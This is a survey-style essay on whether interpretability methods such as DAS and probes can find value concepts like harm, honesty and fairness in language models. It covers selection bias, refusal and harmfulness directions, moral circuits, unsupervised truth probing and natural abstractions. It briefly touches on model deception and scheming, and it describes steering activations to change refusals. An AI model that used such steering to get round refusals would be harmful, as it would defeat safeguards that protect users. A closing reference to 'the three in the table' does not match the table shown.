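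Honesty is also loosely defined. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) discusses Owain Evans and colleagues' distinction between honesty (accurately reporting one's internal representations) and truthfulness (accurately reporting the state of the world). If a network's activations encode Sydney as the capital of Australia, answering "Sydney" is honest but untruthful, and answering "Canberra" is the reverse. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) separates misleading outputs that are a by-product of training from those that serve a goal. A made-up citation might count as deception if by-products of training are included, but not if deception must serve a goal.

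Fairness has formal definitions that conflict. Hosseini and Khanna (2025) tested language models against several of them in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*. Suppose Ana values her share of some goods at 6 out of 10, and Ben values his at 9 out of 10. The division is envy-free, because neither would want to trade. It isn't equitable, because Ben values his share more than Ana values hers. It satisfies Rawlsian maximin, which favours the division that is best for the worst-off person, only if no other division would give both of them shares they value at more than 6.

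*The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023) describes an experiment in which language models picked a pronoun for someone with a given occupation. Instructions could make the models match the real proportion of women in that occupation or avoid gendered pronouns. The researchers took no position on which outcome was better, because the better outcome depends on the context. They would have to take a position before DAS could train on a variable called "unbiased".

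A language model can also supply the labels. *BACH-V* (2026) used GPT-4o to write texts about ten values, including courage, curiosity and equality, and to score each token from 0 to 6 for its relevance to the value. This makes the labels consistent and cheap. But if a direction in another network predicts the courage scores, it shows that the network represents courage in a way that matches GPT-4o's use of the word, which people may not share.

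### How trying many candidates raises the best score

Loose definitions give researchers more candidates to try. Five definitions of harm, 20 layers and ten subspace sizes make 1,000 combinations. Suppose none of them is any good, so each has a true accuracy of 50%, and the researcher tests each on 100 pairs. The number of correct answers then has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. The highest of 1,000 independent results is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean:

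expected best score ≈ 0.50 + 3.24 × 0.05 ≈ 0.66

A researcher who reports only the best-scoring candidate would report an accuracy of about 66% for a variable that doesn't exist. More test pairs reduce this inflation, and with 1,000 pairs the best score would be about 55%. The inflation is also smaller when candidates are similar, as neighbouring layers usually are, because they tend to be right on the same pairs.

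Fresh test data removes this effect, since the winner's expected score on 100 new pairs is 50%. But the new pairs work only once, because a researcher who sees the new score and then picks a different candidate has made them part of the selection.

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), probes distinguished texts about 15 kinds of moral dilemma from neutral texts with an average accuracy of 94.2%. The accuracy for each kind was the highest across 16 layers, on a test set of about four examples. Scores such as 87.5% suggest that these were four pairs, or eight texts. If probes guessed at random and the layers were independent, the best of 16 would average about 80% on eight texts. The 94.2% should therefore be compared with a baseline between 50% and 80%, depending on how independent the layers are. The paper treats the scores as a sign that the dilemmas are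 easy to decode rather than as precise estimates, which seems right.

New pairs don't remove one kind of inflation. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) ask why a direction learned by DAS often changes the output more than copying the whole activation vector does. In one earlier study, a single direction for sentiment scored 109.8% on a scale where copying everything scored 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of orthogonal parts add up to the effect of the whole. If one direction contributes about 110%, the rest must contribute about −10%, so copying only that direction leaves out whatever pushes the output the other way.

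They attribute most of this excess to the cross-entropy loss, which keeps rewarding larger effects. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the loss, to target the effect of replacing the whole input. The excess also appears on test pairs, because the direction does have that effect. A "harm" direction that controls refusals more strongly than the whole activation vector would therefore not be better evidence that the network has such a variable.

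### Changing the definition after a failed test

A researcher can also choose the definition after seeing the results. Suppose people dispute whether ten kinds of source request, such as questions about lock-picking or self-defence, are harmful. Labelling each kind as harmful or not gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible definitions. Suppose also that the learned variable is useless and each kind has ten test pairs. If the researcher gives each kind whichever label fits better, the average score is about 62%. The score is still above 50% only because of selection, and it would return to 50% on fresh pairs if the definition stayed the same.

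Even when the learned variable is real, it is still ambiguous whether it represents the intended value. Suppose a subspace encodes whether an answer would be dangerous but ignores the intentions of the person asking. It gives the wrong label when someone announces a violent plan and then asks for the capital of Chile. The researcher could decide that such requests were alarming but never harmful. This revised definition would fit both the existing pairs and new ones, because it describes what the subspace encodes. More data therefore would not show whether it is still a definition of harm.

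Arithmetic determines whether 17 + 25 needs a carry, so researchers can't change that answer after a search for the carry fails. Revising the definition of a looser concept such as "harm" can be reasonable. People have often improved a concept after learning more about its cases, and a researcher may discover that "harm" covered two different things. But the revised definition is a new hypothesis, and the original one has still failed. Researchers can make such revisions visible by writing down their labels for disputed cases before the search and by reporting IIA separately for each definition that a reasonable person might hold.

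### Harmfulness and refusal

Describing a network with the rule "refuse if the request is harmful" assumes that its refusals reveal what it treats as harmful. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on the chat models Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. They compared the activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole input, which ends with a few fixed tokens after the instruction.

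The models' mistakes were the most informative cases. Harmful requests that a model answered mostly resembled other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but at the end of the input they resembled the harmless requests that it answered. Harmless requests that a model refused showed the opposite pattern.

Zhao and colleagues then calculated a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second, each by subtracting one group's average activation from the other's. Adding either direction made Llama 3 refuse harmless requests, up to 94% of the time for harmfulness and 100% for refusal. Because refusals alone could not distinguish the two directions, the researchers followed each request with a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm. They told the model to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so the model now had to use a word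 that sounds like agreement to judge a request harmful.

For harmless requests such as "how to kill the lights in my room?", adding the harmfulness direction changed replies from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". This is good evidence that the two directions do different things, because the hypotheses predicted opposite answers.

It is weaker evidence that the first direction represents harm. The harmful and harmless requests came from different public datasets, so the people who compiled those datasets had in effect chosen the definition of harm. The harmfulness directions also varied more between categories of risk than the refusal directions did, so "harmful" may cover several variables.

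They also used the activations at the end of the instruction to classify harmful requests that the models had answered. The classifier labeled 93.9% of these requests harmful in Llama 2, but only 59.3% in Llama 3 and 54.6% in Qwen2. The accuracy doesn't show whether the two newer models often failed to detect the harm or whether the dataset counts as harmful some requests that fall outside whatever these models represent.

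Later work supports the separation but makes the causal claim less secure. *HARC* (2026) reports that the two directions are distinct in certain layers, and finds the same structure in five model families. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) applied the test with the added question to newer models. Pushing along the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of replies in Qwen2.5 14B. In Llama 3.1 8B, it reversed 23% at first, but none in a stricter version that matched the size of the push to that of a random direction.

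Reblitz-Richardson also used interchange interventions to test what refusals depend on in OLMo-3, an open model with seven billion parameters. He built the subspace from the average differences between moral and neutral texts in three datasets, instead of learning it with DAS. He then copied increasing numbers of its directions between 42 pairs of matched requests. The table shows the share of a full swap's effect that carried over.

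| Directions copied | Effect on moral judgement | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

The effect on refusal stopped growing after three directions, at about the level that a single harm direction reached alone. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a narrow signal of harm, while moral judgement uses much more of the subspace. The sample is small, and the 95% interval for the one difference he tested ran from −0.07 to 0.39. In Llama 3.1, by contrast, 0.85 of the effect carried over for refusal and 0.79 for judgement. A high-level model in which refusal depends only on harm might therefore fit one network and not another, even if everyone agreed on what harm meant.

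### Moral judgement or judgement in general

Researchers have also looked for variables that represent morality as a whole. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that models encode moral foundations (broad concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty) as distinct linear directions. Steering along these directions predictably changed the models' moral behaviour. But a direction that changes moral answers might also change other kinds of evaluation, so "moral" may be too narrow a name for it.

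Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) wrote pairs of short phrases for an experiment in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. The phrases in each pair differ in how good something is by one standard. "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground" differ morally. "Inspecting the tent before the first camping trip" and "Forgetting the tent before the first camping trip" differ in prudence. Other pairs concerned etiquette, aesthetics or the quality of evidence, and another group described things without judging anyone's conduct.

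Liga and colleagues had already selected ten attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens, in each of 14 models by their effects on an older set of moral pairs. The chosen heads looked fairly specific to morality on those pairs, because in 13 of the models their share of the total effect of all heads was 1.3 to 2.1 times as large as on neutral pairs. The researchers then tested the same heads on new pairs and compared moral judgements with the other kinds of judgement. The ratio fell to 1.00 (97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07) when the prompt contained the word "morally", and to 0.90 when it didn't.

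The heads seemed to serve judgements of conduct in general, so Liga and colleagues tested that description too by adding pairs in which something good or bad merely happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the word "morally", the heads' share was the same for these pairs as for the judgements of conduct. The best description of the heads had therefore widened from moral judgement to judgement of conduct, and then further. Each change came with new pairs that could have contradicted it, and the researchers had written down in advance how they would interpret the main comparisons.

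Most of the sparse autoencoder features that had seemed to mark moral prompts turned out to respond to the word "morally". They responded almost as strongly to the odd phrase "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as to a real moral question. There was still evidence that the models distinguish moral standards from others. Given five examples and asked what each phrase was a matter of, the models chose the same standard as human annotators 81–92% of the time. In seven of eight models, removing or exchanging a direction associated with moral words also weakened moral judgements by 2–11%, more than it weakened other judgements.

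Liga and colleagues did not have to settle any moral disputes, because they tested only clear cases. Five annotators rated 242 pairs, and the researchers dropped 15 for which a second standard seemed as relevant as the intended one. This is sensible for testing whether a component is moral, but it leaves out the cases where the meaning of a value concept is most in doubt. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* examined conflicts between foundations. On average, the directions for the two foundations in a dilemma accounted for only about 12% of the variance of the dilemma's direction.

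### The nearest test of DAS

No published study seems to have used DAS to look for harm, honesty or fairness. In the closest study, *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) gave Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B invented university and job applications. Each listed an applicant's qualifications and a name that suggested a race. Both models favoured some races over others.

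The high-level variable was the applicant's race. To get the expected answer after a swap without writing labels by hand, the researchers put the source applicant's name on the base applicant's profile and recorded the model's own decision. DAS then found subspaces with an IIA of 74–85%. This method works because changing a name leaves the qualifications unchanged. No comparable edit exists for harmfulness, because people who define harm differently would disagree about which changes affect only whether a request is harmful.

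Fairness came in afterwards, when Nguyen and Tan measured whether their intervention had helped. They defined it as giving the same decision to equally qualified applicants of every race. For each set of qualifications q, they compared the decisions D(q, r) for four races r, counting acceptance as 1 and rejection as 0:

BiasScore = 100 × average over q of the standard deviation of D(q, r) across races

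The score is 0 if all four applicants get the same decision and 50 if two get in and two don't. Replacing every applicant's value in the race subspace with an average reduced Gemma's score by 37–57%.

An instruction about affirmative action did even better by this measure, lowering Gemma's score on university admissions from 13.54 to 0.00, because Gemma then rejected everyone. Nguyen and Tan had anticipated this and also required the overall acceptance rate to stay about the same, since the score alone left out part of what they meant by a fair decision.

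They drew qualifications at random, regardless of race, so treating equally qualified applicants equally would also produce roughly equal acceptance rates. Among real applicants, qualifications can differ between groups because opportunities do. Equal treatment and equal acceptance rates then conflict, which is a well-known source of disagreement, and removing race from the network's activations would serve only one of them.

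Even though the labels for race were not in dispute, the subspace was less general than the name "race" suggests. The one from university admissions could reduce bias in hiring, but the method could fail when the prompt's format changed or when the prompt stated an applicant's race outright.

DAS is therefore more likely to mislead researchers about value concepts than about arithmetic, although this is an inference rather than an experimental result. Even linear searches can combine unrelated directions into a false variable, as Sutter and colleagues showed for addition. The labels were fixed in that case, but with a value concept, researchers can adjust the labels too. A control task with arbitrary labels for "harmful" would measure part of this risk, but it would not show which of several meaningful definitions is right.

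### Searching for truth without labels

If labels are the problem, one response is to do without them. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues tried this for truth in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, one ending in "yes" and the other in "no". Exactly one of these is true, so the probabilities that a probe assigns to them should add up to 1. If p⁺ and p⁻ are these probabilities, the loss for each question is

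Loss = ( p⁺ − (1 − p⁻) )² + ( min(p⁺, p⁻) )²

The first term penalises inconsistency, and the second rules out a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. Across six models and ten datasets, the probe was on average 4% more accurate than the models' own answers, although it was trained without labels for which answers were correct. Burns and colleagues hoped that such a method could reveal what a network had learned even when its output was false.

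Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that the loss doesn't single out truth. A probe can get zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter z. If the probe outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't, the probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is zero. A probe that identified the true statements perfectly could not get a lower loss.

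The proof allows any function as the probe, but a linear probe can't represent every property, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. When they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to questions about film reviews, the probe tended to separate the questions by which word they contained instead of by whether the review was positive or negative. When the text mentioned the opinion of a character called Alice, the probe could learn Alice's opinion.

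In 2024, Walter Laurito and colleagues tried to remove such distractions in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* by grouping similar activations and normalising each group before training the probe. This made the probe much better at finding the intended answers, but they acknowledge that the method doesn't distinguish what a model knows from what a character it is simulating would know.

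Another approach is to look for a whole set of labels that fit together. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues chose labels that a language model could predict from one another. Training on these labels worked as well as training on correct ones for mathematics and common misconceptions. The method failed for an invented preference for poems that mention the sun. It can therefore recover a concept that is already prominent in the model, but someone has to know in advance that this is the concept they want.

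### Whether the world fixes the concept

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue for the natural abstraction view, which holds that the structure of the world makes some summaries useful to any system that learns to predict it, and that many concepts are such summaries. People and neural networks should then often arrive at roughly the same concepts, and more data should bring their concepts closer together.

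They make this precise with the idea of a natural latent, a hidden variable Λ that meets two conditions. Mediation means that once Λ is known, different parts of the data give no further information about one another. Redundancy means that Λ can be worked out from the data even if any one part is missing. If 2,000 flips of a biased coin are divided into two halves, the coin's bias comes close to meeting both conditions. Someone who knows the bias learns nothing about the second half from the first, and either half is enough to estimate the bias to within a few percentage points.

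In *Natural Latents: Latent Variables Stable Across Ontologies* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents that make the same predictions but use different hidden variables. They prove that a natural latent in one agent's model is a function of the other's variables, provided those variables also meet the mediation condition. If harm were a natural latent, a researcher could therefore expect to find it in any network that predicts the relevant data well enough, and disputes about the label would be factual.

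Clear cases give this view some support. The five annotators in the study by Liga and colleagues almost always agreed about which version of a phrase was better, with an agreement score of 0.977 out of 1. The geometry of the moral directions in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* also matched human moral perception. Both results would be hard to explain if value concepts were arbitrary.

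The conditions look much less plausible for the disputed requests. Suppose a request is "harmful" if it has either dangerous content or hostile intent, and that 20% of requests have dangerous content, 10% have hostile intent, and the two are independent. Then only 10% of harmful requests with dangerous content have hostile intent, compared with all of those without it. Mediation fails because, once we know a request is harmful, its content is informative about its intent. Redundancy fails too, because someone who sees only harmless content can't tell whether the request is harmful.

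Dangerous content and hostile intent might each be natural latents even though the combination isn't. More data could then show that a network has these two variables and help researchers find them, but it wouldn't determine which one a developer should call "harm" or which one refusals should depend on. Similarly, people who disagree about what makes admissions fair can agree on every prediction about who will apply, who will get in and how well they will do. The theorem is about variables that help with prediction, so it doesn't settle their dispute about what the university ought to do.

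A defender of natural abstraction could reply that the way people use the word "harmful" is part of the data. A network trained on enough text would learn that usage, including how it varies between groups. This seems right, and it could settle what a particular community means by the word. But it would support one shared variable only if separately trained networks agreed on cases like the three in the table, and people agreed with them.
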